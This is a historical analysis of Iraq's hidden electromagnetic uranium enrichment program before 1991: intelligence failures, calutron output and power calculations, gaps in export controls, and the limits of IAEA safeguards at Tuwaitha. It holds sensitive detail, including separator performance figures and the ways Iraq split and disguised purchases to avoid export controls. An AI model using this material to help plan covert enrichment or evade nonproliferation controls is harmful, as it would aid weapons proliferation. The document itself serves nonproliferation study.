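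The absence of EMIS from the released 1989 and 1990 documents shows almost nothing about what the agencies expected. The Defense Intelligence Agency's released text has only a few sentences on nuclear weapons, and the CIA deleted lines right next to its remark about enrichment, where a mention of EMIS would belong. Davis and Kay provide better evidence for those years. They used intelligence from several governments during the inspections and still concluded that the agencies had overlooked the method. They add that even after inspectors had begun to understand the role of EMIS, some experts on nuclear technology found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on it so heavily.

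### The centrifuge purchases

Western governments did discover a secret Iraqi enrichment effort before the war. *Early Western Assessments* (1998), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, summarizes what they knew by early 1990. It does not name its sources, so it carries less weight than the declassified papers, but it fits them well. Iraq had been trying since at least mid-1988 to buy centrifuge parts and technology in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France, with partial success. It had also obtained confidential documents on German centrifuges, though nobody knew exactly how, and had tried to recruit German experts.

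Iraq had no nuclear power plants running or under construction, so it had no obvious civilian use for enriched uranium. Western governments concluded that it wanted highly enriched uranium for weapons. According to FAS, they thought the centrifuge work was still at an early stage and that a weapons program was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant outside support.

This assessment was mostly right. Iraq did have an early-stage centrifuge program. The analysts also understood how Iraq bought equipment. The CIA had noticed that Iraq spread the drawings for its missile parts among many companies so that no single company could easily work out what the project was.

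The centrifuge discovery may have made the calutrons harder to find. Investigators could trace Iraq's attempts to buy export-controlled centrifuge parts, but the main calutron equipment was not export-controlled. And once analysts had found a secret enrichment program that explained Iraq's behavior, they had less reason to look for a second one. No released document shows that they reasoned this way, but such reasoning would explain how they could be right about Iraq's intentions and still miss its largest enrichment plant.

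The forecasts were roughly right. The CIA wrote in 1983 that Iraq would not have the material for a weapon before the 1990s, and it did not. Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in mid-1993 at the earliest, and probably a year or two after that, which is only somewhat earlier than the dates the agencies gave in 1989 and 1990. The agencies were partly lucky, because the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iraq had no ready source of bomb material when Iraq was building one that kept breaking down.

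### Why calutrons looked hopeless

There were several good reasons to dismiss calutrons. The basic one was their low throughput, according to a 1983 book on enrichment by Krass and colleagues from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

Iraq's production ion source was meant to deliver a beam of 150 milliamperes. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, one such beam would carry 0.15 × 86,400 = 12,960 coulombs of charge. Each ion carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the beam would carry about 8.1 × 10²² ions a day, or 32 grams of uranium. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235 by weight, so about 0.23 grams of the daily total would be uranium-235.

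The beam also uses a lot of electricity. Accelerating 150 milliamperes through 35,000 volts takes 5.25 kilowatts, or 126 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, for those 0.23 grams. A kilogram of 90% HEU therefore takes about 500,000 kWh, even if the separator collects every atom of uranium-235 and the magnets, heaters and pumps use no electricity.

For the other methods, engineers measure the sorting a given enrichment requires in separative work units (SWU). Making a kilogram of 90% HEU from natural uranium takes roughly 200 SWU. Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,400–2,500 kWh per SWU, and modern centrifuges use about 50–60. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gives a smaller difference, with diffusion using 20 times as much electricity as centrifuges.

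| Method | Electricity for 1 kg of HEU |
|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | about 11,000 kWh |
| Gaseous diffusion | about 500,000 kWh |
| EMIS, accelerating the ions only | about 500,000 kWh |
| EMIS, whole plant | about 50 million kWh |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes Tarmiya would have made its planned 15 kg of HEU a year while drawing half of what its 175-megawatt substation could supply. The true figure could easily be half or double this estimate, but even then EMIS would have used at least fifty times as much electricity as diffusion and thousands of times as much as centrifuges. FAS's *Uranium Production* gives this heavy electricity use as the reason the United States abandoned the method.

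The other objections were that the process needed a large workforce and that operators had to stop the machines often to empty and clean them. The great powers could all have enriched uranium this way but had settled on other methods. Erkman and colleagues survey electromagnetic separation in eight countries, including the Soviet Union, China and Israel, so specialists in many places knew the technology.

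These objections are much weaker against a small plant. At 5 cents per kWh, the 50 million kWh needed for each kilogram costs $2.5 million. No seller of reactor fuel could stay in business at that cost, but the electricity for 15 kg a year would cost less than $40 million, and Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq also had very large hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time. A small plant would also need far fewer workers. Y-12 had 22,000 workers, or about 19 for each of its 1,152 tanks. At that ratio, Tarmiya's 90 planned separators would have needed about 1,700 people, and Iraq's weapons effort employed more than 20,000.

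A government that wanted HEU badly enough could evidently put up with an inefficient plant, which was also a reason not to judge enrichment methods by their electricity use. SIPRI describes a South African process that sent uranium gas spiraling down the inside of a tube and used 3,000–3,500 kWh per SWU, more than diffusion. South Africa had announced in April 1981 that it had enriched uranium to 45%, and Krass and colleagues thought it might have used this process.

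The same book treats chemical enrichment as an "object lesson" in how hard it is to predict which methods will work. Reviewers had dismissed it as too slow and expensive, some as late as 1975. French researchers announced a working process in 1977, and a Japanese company followed. So experts knew that their judgments of enrichment methods could become outdated, but the surprise in that case came from a new technique. Analysts who expect new techniques will watch lasers, as the CIA did in 1979 and 1983, but have no particular reason to reconsider the calutron.

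### Modern controls and the output of seventy separators

Davis and Kay thought that specialists had judged electromagnetic separation by its performance in the Second World War. The Iraqis added microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-assisted manufacturing, which made the machines more precise and reliable and shortened the time between runs. By their account, these changes raised the share of time the machines ran to more than 50%, and the failure to allow for such gains was an important cause of the general misjudgment.

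The effect on output is easy to calculate. The Tarmiya design called for beams of 150 milliamperes and an availability of 55%. Davis and Kay do not say how many beams a first-stage separator had, but Albright gives four ion sources for each R120, so 70 separators would have had 280. The yearly total is

0.227 g × 280 × 365 × 0.55 ≈ 12.8 kg of uranium-235

This is an upper limit for natural uranium, since it assumes that every uranium-235 ion lands in the right pocket and that no material is lost in chemical processing or the second stage. At Albright's figure of about 14 grams a month each, 70 R120s would produce 11.8 kg a year, which is nearly the same result.

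| Beam current | Availability | Uranium-235 per year | Equivalent in 93% HEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mA (design) | 55% (design) | 12.8 kg | 13.7 kg |
| 150 mA | 100% | 23.2 kg | 25.0 kg |
| 100 mA | 25% | 3.9 kg | 4.2 kg |
| 100 mA | 15% | 2.3 kg | 2.5 kg |

Iraq planned to make 15 kg of HEU a year at Tarmiya, and Davis and Kay estimate 15–30 kg at design performance. The calculation supports only the bottom of that range, or slightly less. Natural uranium would not have given 30 kg at the design current even if the machines had never stopped. To reach 30 kg at 55% availability, Iraq would have needed feed with at least twice the natural share of uranium-235. It had hoped to get such feed from gaseous diffusion, but that project failed.

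The last two rows use the performance Iraq had actually reached. In one Tarmiya separator, the ion sources were approaching 100 milliamperes at an availability of 15–25%. Seventy separators performing at that level would have produced 18–30% of the design output and needed roughly four to six years to collect enough for one bomb. Davis and Kay's figure of more than 50% was therefore probably a goal that Tarmiya had not yet reached.

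Even the estimates in the lower rows are probably too high. The 685 grams of enriched uranium that Tarmiya produced contained only 20–27 grams of uranium-235. Eight separators running at the reduced rates would have collected that much in about a month.

The same arithmetic can be used to check postwar estimates. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Their estimate is about right if all the machines had met their design values and Iraq had gone from 8 separators in January 1991 to 70 in February 1993, as it intended. The plant would then have collected about 15 kg of uranium-235 in those 25 months. But Iraq had been adding about one separator a month, and at that pace the other 62 would have taken more than five years.

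*If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (July 1991), reported that knowledgeable people now believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of 1991. The calutrons could not have produced the material for it, because eight of them working perfectly all year would have collected about 1.5 kg of uranium-235, too little for a bomb.

### How serious the error was

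Davis and Kay are right that leaving out EMIS was a major error, but their point about modern controls explains only part of it. Underrating the controls might lead an analyst to predict too small an output, but it does not explain why nobody seems to have predicted the plant. Even without computers and with an availability of only 25%, seventy separators at the design current would have collected almost 6 kg of uranium-235 a year, enough for a bomb every two and a half years. Any agency that had expected such a plant would have looked for it.

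A better explanation is that analysts ranked the methods by how well they worked, while Iraq also cared about how easily it could get the parts and whether anyone would notice. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had dropped gaseous diffusion partly because they did not think they could buy the supplies without attracting attention. Parts for the calutron were easier to buy unnoticed. According to a piece in the Los Angeles Times, iron cores and copper wire were too common for anyone to control their export, and a 1958 book described the equipment, the problems the Americans had met and how to solve them. An analyst who took concealment into account would have had to rank EMIS much higher.

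Davis and Kay also suggest that politics may have made things easier for Iraq, because the United States leaned toward Iraq in its war with Iran and the raid on Osirak had annoyed people at the IAEA. They give no example of an official who ignored a warning. The declassified assessments don't read as if the analysts were protecting Iraq, either. The analysts wrote in 1979 that Iraq wanted the option of building a bomb, and in 1990 that it was probably working on one.

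The mistake had consequences when the war began. According to FAS, the American target list of 16 January 1991 contained two nuclear targets. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites used in the program, sixteen of which they classed as main facilities.

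## Buying iron, copper and power supplies abroad

Iraq began buying equipment for its calutrons in 1982 and continued until the UN embargo of August 1990. Most of the sellers were companies in Western Europe, the United States and Japan, whose governments wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, no country explicitly controlled the export of these goods at the time. The purchases left traces in order books and shipping papers, but exporters did not have to apply for licenses, which would have brought the sales to an official's attention.

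### What the plant needed

A calutron plant needs large amounts of soft iron, copper and graphite, and many vacuum pumps and power supplies. Soft iron is nearly pure iron that magnetizes easily. Blocks of it form the poles on either side of each vacuum chamber, and other pieces, called return irons, complete the magnetic circuit. Tarmiya's 90 planned separators needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron, about 110 tonnes each. According to Davis and Kay, one of the large magnets, with its coil, was about 5.5 m across and weighed more than 50 tons.

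The coils carry so much current that they need cooling, so their makers use hollow copper conductor and pump water through it.

Power supplies take up less room but are harder to make, because the voltage has to stay very steady. The radius of an ion's path varies with the square root of the voltage, so a 1% drop in voltage shrinks the radius by 0.5%. In an R120 the ions land 2.4 m from where they started, and the beam therefore shifts by

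2.4 m × 0.005 = 12 mm

A 1% drop in the accelerating voltage would shift the beam by most of the 15 mm between the two isotopes, sending much of the uranium-238 into or near the pocket meant for uranium-235. The magnet current has to be steadier still, because a 1% change in the field changes the beam's radius by a full 1%. Tarmiya's separators were to have 320 ion sources in total and needed almost 1,500 power supplies, or four to five per source.

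### Why the export lists left these goods out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members from exporting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making plutonium or enriched uranium unless the resulting material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not specify this equipment, so an informal group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) contains the November 1990 version.

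This list has a general heading for isotope separation plants, which would presumably have covered a complete calutron, but nobody was going to sell Iraq one. The detailed entries describe only centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, down to the width of the rotor tubes and the size of the pores in the barriers. Two methods that use fast-moving gas have headings without details, and EMIS is missing. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993), a Polish diplomat's account of export controls, the committee had revised the list several times and had added equipment for centrifuges, diffusion and the reprocessing of reactor fuel. The people who wrote the list evidently expected the same methods as the intelligence analysts did.

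Even if the list had included calutrons, it would not have covered most of what Iraq bought, because a block of iron or a coil of copper is not especially designed for anything nuclear. The list did cover nuclear-grade graphite, with impurities equivalent to less than 5 parts per million of boron, if one country bought more than 30 tonnes in a year. This purity matters in a reactor because boron absorbs neutrons, but graphite in a calutron only has to catch ions and withstand heat. Iraq bought the next grade down from one French and two British companies to avoid export permits. It also tried to make its own in 1988, with poor results, and gave up the following year because it had no trouble importing graphite.

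### The iron orders

Iraq planned to make most of the large parts itself and bought lathes, presses, furnaces and computer-controlled milling machines to do so. In 1988 a foreign contractor built a foundry at a state factory, the Nassr General Establishment, but the contract did not include the know-how for making iron of the right quality, and the foundry could not produce such iron until June 1990. Until then, Iraq had to order the heaviest parts of its secret plant from Europe.

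Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes of iron, including 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya. Iraq declared that it had made another 2,000 tonnes for Tarmiya domestically by 1991. If that is true, its foundry had produced about 270 tonnes a month since June 1990 and would have needed about 16 more months to make the remaining 4,400 tonnes, which was soon enough for the plant's planned completion in 1993.

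The IAEA's report on its eighth inspection (1991) describes how Iraq placed some of these orders. The State Establishment for Electrical Industries, an Iraqi company with no obvious nuclear connection, ordered six large iron pieces from a West European foundry, which shipped them directly to Iraq. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry. Six had the same specifications as the Iraqi order, twelve were halves of the same shape, and ten were parts of return irons. The foundry sent this second batch to a German seaport, where it was redirected to Iraq.

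The inspectors concluded the matching pieces were cores for the R120 magnets. If two halves made one core, the two orders came to 18 cores, far too few for 70 separators. The foundry's managers said the intermediary would have ordered more if the foundry could have met its schedule. The inspectors therefore suspected other foundries had received similar orders, and the later count of six companies confirmed this.

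The pieces left Europe in rough form, and the Al Radwan plant in Iraq finished machining them. The IAEA thought that the foundry might have known Iraq was the customer, but that the unfinished pieces "provided no clue as to their intended use". That seems fair about the iron itself, but the orders did contain a clue, because two apparently unrelated customers wanted the same unusual shape at the same time. A foundry manager could have found several innocent explanations, such as two contractors working on one project, and had no legal duty to ask.

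Iraq was just as careful with its own factories. Their managers told the inspectors that people arrived with drawings and materials, did not say who they were, and took everything away when the work was done.

When other parts fell behind schedule, Iraq sent that work abroad too. It asked a Polish company to rough-machine about 100 pieces to hold coils and magnets, and a Chinese company supplied about 230 similar parts. An Italian company made about 2,100 pieces for ion sources and graphite collectors. These were probably the most recognizable calutron parts Iraq ordered abroad, although a machine shop working from separate drawings might not have seen how they fitted together.

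### The purchases that worried the Iraqis

Iraqi officials told interviewers that two kinds of purchase had made them nervous. One was hollow copper conductor, because it was so specialized. Iraq could not make it and bought about 800 tonnes between 1983 and 1990, all from Outokumpu, a Finnish metals company. By the time of the embargo, about 540 of the 600 tonnes ordered for the R120 and R60 separators had arrived, which was almost enough for Tarmiya. As far as the Iraqis could tell, Outokumpu never became suspicious.

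Very few companies made high-voltage power supplies, and Iraq feared that a large order to any of them would alarm the seller's government. It bought about 40 for the R120s from seven makers: Bruker and Heinzinger in Germany, Danfysik in Denmark, OCEM in Italy, and Universal Voltronics, ELMA and Hipotronics in the United States. The average order was about six, a number that a university laboratory might well buy. Iraqi engineers then took several of the power supplies apart and copied them. They still had to import most of the components, but these were cheap and easy to find, and when one was not, the engineers substituted something simpler.

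The best-documented of these orders went to Universal Voltronics. In December 1988 a purchasing office listed under Iraq's Ministry of Industry agreed to buy six power supplies, with spare parts and two weeks' training for up to three engineers, for about $1 million. The office certified in a letter that it would use the equipment to develop radio-frequency generators and heaters and to test components at high voltage. The company accepted this explanation because it fitted the general specifications. But five of the six supplies were to have the voltage stability that EMIS requires. Heating equipment does not normally need such a steady voltage, though some kinds of testing might. An engineer who compared the letter with the specifications could therefore have questioned the stated use.

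Price may have been another reason to copy the power supplies. At about $170,000 each, 1,500 of them would have cost about $250 million, a large share of an enrichment program that cost something over $1 billion. This estimate is rough because the contract included training and spares, and many of the 1,500 were probably simpler models.

Iraq was less cautious about buying vacuum pumps. Its engineers said they could have built their own but found they could buy enough for Tarmiya without attracting attention. The pumps came from Leybold-Heraeus in Germany, Balzers in Switzerland and a supplier in Osaka, Japan. In 1988–89, a foreign company also helped build a plant near Tarmiya that supplied the pumps with liquid nitrogen.

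| Item | Needed for Tarmiya | Bought abroad | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron | about 10,000 t | over 5,600 t, of which 3,600 t for Tarmiya | six European companies |
| Hollow copper conductor | slightly over 540 t | about 800 t, of which 540 t for R120s and R60s | one Finnish company |
| High-voltage power supplies | almost 1,500 of all kinds | about 40 | seven companies in four countries |
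| Vacuum diffusion pumps | not reported | all of them | three companies in three countries |
| Graphite | not reported | nearly all | three companies in two countries |

These figures depend heavily on what Iraq chose to declare. By late 1991 Iraqi officials had removed most of the purchasing records. They had also taken manufacturers' tags off equipment, filed off serial numbers and, between two inspections, painted over the maker's details on a machine inspectors had already found. The inspectors could check some orders with the sellers, as they did with the foundry, but there may have been purchases that neither Iraq nor the seller reported.

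One request did involve nuclear material. Iraq said that in December 1989 or January 1990 it had asked Brazil for about five tonnes of LEU outside IAEA safeguards, enough to feed one plant for about two years and raise its output to 40–50 kg of HEU a year. Brazil refused. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks finds the refusal believable, because Brazil was trying to improve its reputation at the time, but is skeptical that Iraq had made no earlier attempts. Some people in Brazil therefore probably knew that Iraq wanted tonnes of unsafeguarded enriched uranium. But LEU can feed centrifuges as well as calutrons, so the request did not show which method Iraq was using.

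### Who could have added up the orders

Davis and Kay call it an open question whether purchases on this scale should have made intelligence agencies suspicious. The answer depends on which purchases an agency could see and whether it considered that they might be for calutrons.

Even the total amount of iron was unremarkable, since a few thousand tonnes over several years is little for a country that was building factories and fighting a long war. But anyone who saw thousands of tonnes of magnet iron, hundreds of tonnes of hollow conductor, large vacuum pumps and very stable high-voltage supplies all going to Iraq would have concluded that someone there was building enormous electromagnets with a vacuum between the poles. Only a very large accelerator laboratory or a calutron plant would need all this, and an accelerator laboratory would have had little reason to hide behind an electrical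 company and a purchasing office.

No seller saw the combination of iron, copper and power supplies. Outokumpu knew how much copper it had sold but not about the iron, and the foundry knew about its own two orders but not about the other five iron suppliers. An order for 1,500 power supplies could have given the clearest warning, because hardly any physics laboratory needs that many. But Iraq imported only 40 and made copies, so no foreign supplier received an order that large.

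West Germany's government was probably in the best position to notice Iraq's purchases. Two German companies sold Iraq power supplies and a third sold it pumps. Siemens was a major supplier of electrical equipment for Tarmiya through the plant's Yugoslav builder, and at least one shipment of magnet iron passed through a German port. But because exporters needed no license for these goods, no office in Bonn had a reason to compile the records.

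No international office could do it either. Members of the Zangger Committee sent one another confidential yearly reports on nuclear exports, but only on exports to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq belonged to the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a wider group of exporting countries with a similar list, did not meet between the autumn of 1977 and March 1991. Strulak, who chaired its 1992 meeting, writes that Eastern and Western countries both tried to revive it during those years. He blames their failure mainly on the commercial interests of some suppliers who did not want stricter rules.

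Intelligence agencies could have combined trade data, shipping records and tips from companies. Investigating every buyer of graphite or vacuum pumps would have been impractical, since laboratories everywhere use both. But the Iraqis' own worries suggest a much smaller search, limited to power supplies and conductor. If an agency had considered that Iraq might be building calutrons, it could have taken a few weeks to ask most of the few companies that made suitable equipment about orders from Iraq. It would have found orders for about 40 power supplies and hundreds of tonnes of conductor.

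The 1990 trigger list already contained a note that some centrifuge parts are neither unusual nor hard to make, but that a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use". It had a similar note on diffusion equipment. The same reasoning applies to calutron magnets, but the list had no entry for calutrons.

### Centrifuge goods got through as well

Iraq's centrifuge program needed goods on the control lists and obtained them. Inspectors found plenty of maraging steel, a very strong steel used for centrifuge rotors, as well as carbon fiber rotors and machines for forming rotor tubes. Davis and Kay also report 300 tons of aluminum tubing, enough for 2,500 centrifuge housings, and iron cores for 10,000 centrifuge motors. A plant with 1,500 centrifuges could have made enough HEU for one bomb a year.

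Much of this equipment was far more revealing of its purpose than rough iron. A welding machine came with a fixture to hold rotor tubes, and a forming machine came with tools shaped for making them. The IAEA thought some manufacturers might not have known that Iraq was the final customer. It thought the intermediaries certainly knew this, and must have known, or could have worked out, what the equipment was for.

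One of the main intermediaries was H+H Metalform, a German machine maker in which Iraq had bought a half share. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes its role. When Iraq needed a product, Dietrich Hinze, a co-owner of H+H, telephoned one manufacturer after another to ask whether an Iraqi delegation could visit. Many refused, but he always found at least one that agreed. The Iraqis brought a cover story each time, telling one company that they needed valves to repair the bombed French reactor and another that aluminum tubes were for the oil industry. They bought about 1,000 sets of the tiny balls and pins for the centrifuges' bottom bearings from Swiss makers of dental drills, who were unlikely to suspect anything.

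H+H also brought Iraq two German centrifuge experts, Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler. Stemmler gave the Iraqis classified designs. He worked for MAN, a company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. In September 1988 he asked a colleague there for centrifuge documents and admitted that Iraq or Iran was interested. The colleague refused and tried to talk him out of it, but then suggested that they both forget the conversation.

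People who understood centrifuges did notice Iraq's work on them, and some of what they noticed became known. In 1990, when Western governments already knew of the centrifuge purchases, German officials and journalists questioned Stemmler about the laboratory he had visited. His drivers had taken a roundabout route, so he placed it in southeastern Baghdad. It was actually at Rashdiya, north of the city, and nobody found it until after the war. In 1994 a German court convicted senior H+H officials of violating export rules on conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of their centrifuge work in 1995 and 1996 but brought no further charges.

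The control lists therefore did little to stop the centrifuge purchases. They probably made the purchases easier to recognize, because officials and companies had a description of centrifuge parts and a reason to suspect anyone who wanted them. No such description existed for calutron parts. Centrifuge purchases were also more visible because the parts are more distinctive and Iraq relied on talkative foreign experts to make them.

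### The lists after 1991

The NSG met again in The Hague in March 1991, with 26 countries present, and decided to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Strulak writes that suppliers had begun to agree on the need for tighter controls in late 1990 and that the Gulf War made this urgent. The discovery of the calutrons cannot have prompted the decision, because the first UN inspection began only in May. But the suppliers negotiated the details over the following year, while inspectors were finding out what Iraq had bought.

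As a result, 27 countries meeting in Warsaw in April 1992 adopted export rules for a list of some 65 dual-use items. In its *1992 Public statement Warsaw*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group called this the most important export control initiative of recent years. Under the rules, which took effect in January 1993, governments should refuse an export if the buyer intends to use it in a nuclear explosives program or in nuclear work outside safeguards, or if the risk of such use is unacceptable. All the countries named above as sources of calutron equipment took part except China and Yugoslavia.

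The new arrangement also made it easier to connect separate orders. According to the group's history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members now tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and the others are to consult the country that refused before approving such a sale. They also share information about suspicious buying. This makes it harder for a purchaser to go on to the next country, as Hinze went on to the next company, provided that some government has already refused him.

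The Zangger Committee did not give calutrons their own entry on its trigger list until 1994, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994). The entry covers ion sources with a total beam current of at least 50 milliamperes, a third of the design current of a single Iraqi source. It also covers magnet poles more than 2 m across and high-voltage supplies that provide at least 20,000 volts and 1 ampere and hold their voltage to within 0.01% for eight hours. A 0.01% change in voltage would move the beam in an R120 by about a tenth of a millimeter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same limits for poles and high-voltage supplies in its export rules.

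These limits would have covered Iraq's finished magnet poles, which were about 4.5 m across, and perhaps some of its power supplies. They may not have covered the rough castings, because the entry applies only to poles "especially designed or prepared" for a separator, and Iraq had ordered its iron in a form that hid that purpose. The entry does not mention hollow copper conductor or ordinary graphite.

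In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a "catch-all" rule that gives governments a basis for controlling unlisted goods if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use them in a nuclear weapons program. An official could use this rule to stop a shipment of plain iron blocks, but only after someone had worked out what the blocks might be for.

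## International inspectors at Tuwaitha

Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. The inspectors came to check a small stock of declared nuclear material, mostly reactor fuel. They had access to four places on a site with hundreds of buildings, and the calutrons were elsewhere on the site. No government had given the agency a reason to look further, and its own rules and habits discouraged it from asking to see more.

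### What safeguards covered

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, Iraq had promised not to make nuclear weapons and to declare all its nuclear material. Under safeguards, the state listed its material, and inspectors counted and measured it, compared the results with the operating records and sometimes installed cameras to detect any movement of it between visits. As Davis and Kay point out, safeguards applied only to declared nuclear material, not to facilities.

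An audit of this kind cannot detect uranium that the state never listed. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reports that Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium, some imported and some extracted from its own phosphate ore. Iraq had made calutron feed from this stock, so the declared reactor fuel stayed where it was and the accounts balanced.

Three former inspectors describe the visits in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Rich Hooper, who inspected Iraq after the war, lists the four places open to the agency: a Soviet-built reactor, a very small French-built one, a store for fresh fuel and a pilot laboratory for making fuel. According to Thorne, these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

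Inspectors visited in April and November, according to Jacques Baute, who later headed the agency's Iraq team. On that schedule, they would have made about 18 visits between the start of EMIS work in 1982 and the war, ten of them after January 1986, when the separators at Tuwaitha first separated uranium.

*Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, notes that inspectors did not normally have access even to buildings next door to the ones they inspected. The agency could request a special inspection anywhere if it could not do its job otherwise, but it had to name specific locations and show why it needed to see them. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, told PNNL that people were reluctant to use this power because it implied that the state was under suspicion. The agency never used it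 in Iraq, and Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for a special inspection there or offered data to support one.

At first, wider access would not have helped inspectors detect the EMIS program, because there was no separator at Tuwaitha to find. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023) summarizes a British telegram sent from Baghdad in December 1981, six months after Israel bombed Osirak. Unexploded bombs had hampered an earlier inspection of Tuwaitha, but two inspectors had just visited with unrestricted access and found the radioactive material intact in an underground cellar. Iraq was choosing EMIS at about that time.

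### How Iraq hid the work

After the Israeli raid, Iraq built an earth bank more than 30 m high around the whole of Tuwaitha. It put anti-aircraft guns on top and surrounded the site with towers joined by wires to stop low-flying aircraft. These defenses had an obvious purpose and were not suspicious in themselves, but the bank also blocked the view. The agency found only after the war what Perricos, quoted in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities*, called "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before". Most of the secret development work had taken place there.

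Perricos says this came as a surprise, but it can't have been a complete one. Thorne writes that the inspected areas were clearly only part of the activity at Tuwaitha, and that the press had speculated for years about secret work. The inspectors evidently knew there was more to the site but had no hard information about what Iraq was doing there.

Besides EMIS, Tuwaitha housed the gaseous diffusion project and most of the work on chemical enrichment. According to the IAEA, Iraq wanted chemical enrichment to supply low enriched feed for the calutrons. Kay's list of Iraqi concealment methods, reported in an article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington policy group, includes constructing buildings inside other buildings at Tuwaitha and sharply reducing the emissions that left the site.

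*An Insider's Story* (Hamza, 1998), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is a first-hand account of the weapons program. According to the Middle East Policy Council's summary of Hamza's claims, Iraqi escorts led the inspectors along planned routes from which they could see none of the buildings used for secret research, and staff spent days beforehand rehearsing answers to possible questions. The article also says that an Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid al-Saji, had served as an IAEA inspector, and that Iraq learned from this how the agency worked.

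People who knew Hamza disagree about how far to trust him. O'Neill (2001), drawing on interviews from his time with ISIS between 1997 and 1999, describes him as a senior nuclear scientist who for a time led the work on the weapon itself. Khadduri, the program's former document manager, accused him of greatly exaggerating his role. Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programs before he defected in 1995, called him "a professional liar". Albright later said that Hamza had good information about the years before he left Iraq but had then begun making irresponsible statements. Hamza's later claims that Iraq still had active weapons programs were false. His memories of the 1980s are probably more reliable, but they need corroboration.

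Other sources support some of Hamza's claims. Perricos confirms that Iraq escorted the inspectors closely, and both he and Hooper confirm that the inspectors never entered large parts of the site. Testimony from before Hamza left Iraq in 1994 also supports the story of the former inspector. In *Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Milhollin (1993), who directed an American arms-control group, told Congress that an Iraqi official had used his experience as a former agency inspector to help outwit the current ones. Milhollin did not name the official, who was probably al-Saji.

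Hamza is the only source for the carefully planned routes and the days of rehearsal. They are plausible, but they may not have mattered much, since inspectors were allowed into only four places anyway. Hamza also said that Iraq built nothing underground because it had learned how well satellites could find such sites, but Kay lists underground facilities among Iraq's methods of concealment.

There is better evidence that Iraq cheated in the part of Tuwaitha that the agency did inspect. Davis and Kay report that Iraq began evading safeguards at the Soviet reactor in 1988. It put nuclear fuel into a model fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. It made another 3 grams from fuel elements that the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards, for a total far below the several kilograms that a bomb needs.

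After invading Kuwait, Iraq also planned to use the gap between inspections to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, about 26 kg in all. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the Iraqis later admitted to UN inspectors that they had intended to divert the fuel after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have the metal ready by April 1991, when the next inspection would normally have been due. Iraq seems to have timed the plan around the inspection schedule, which it knew without help from a former inspector.

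### The agency's share of the blame

Milhollin complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency had consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary" while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. He saw a conflict of interest, because the agency promotes nuclear power as well as inspecting it. In his view, catching a country making a bomb would show that someone should not have sold it nuclear equipment, so the agency has an incentive to find nothing wrong. He added that the agency spent most of its inspection money on Germany, Japan and Canada. Another Washington Institute paper argues that the inspections in Iraq before 1990 created a false sense of security.

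In the PNNL interviews, Baute replies that "it's always easy to find a scapegoat". In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), he blames the whole international community, which designed inspections on the assumption that states would keep their treaty promises. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency assumed that national intelligence services would discover secret programs. Even Milhollin thought it unfair to criticize the agency for not doing a job it had not been set up to do.

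Milhollin was too generous in accepting that Iraq's cooperation had been exemplary at the places the agency inspected. Iraq's secret plutonium work shows that it wasn't. The amount of plutonium was tiny, but the agency had failed at its own job of checking what happened at a declared reactor.

The defense that the agency had no mandate holds for routine visits but is otherwise overstated, because the agency could already request special inspections. It also concluded in 1995 that its existing agreements allowed it to collect dust samples wherever its inspectors had access, which suggests that it could legally have done so in the 1980s if it had had the technique. Hooper offered a more convincing defense when he told PNNL that the obstacle was always a lack of information, never the legal right of physical access. The agency could hardly have demanded to see a particular building at Tuwaitha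 without some evidence about what was in it.

The agency also had no intelligence about EMIS, since no government seems to have understood that Iraq was using it. Western governments did know about Iraq's centrifuge purchases by early 1990, and Baute says that even open sources gave clear indications in the late 1980s. He thinks the agency could have used those indications if someone had thought to push it to.

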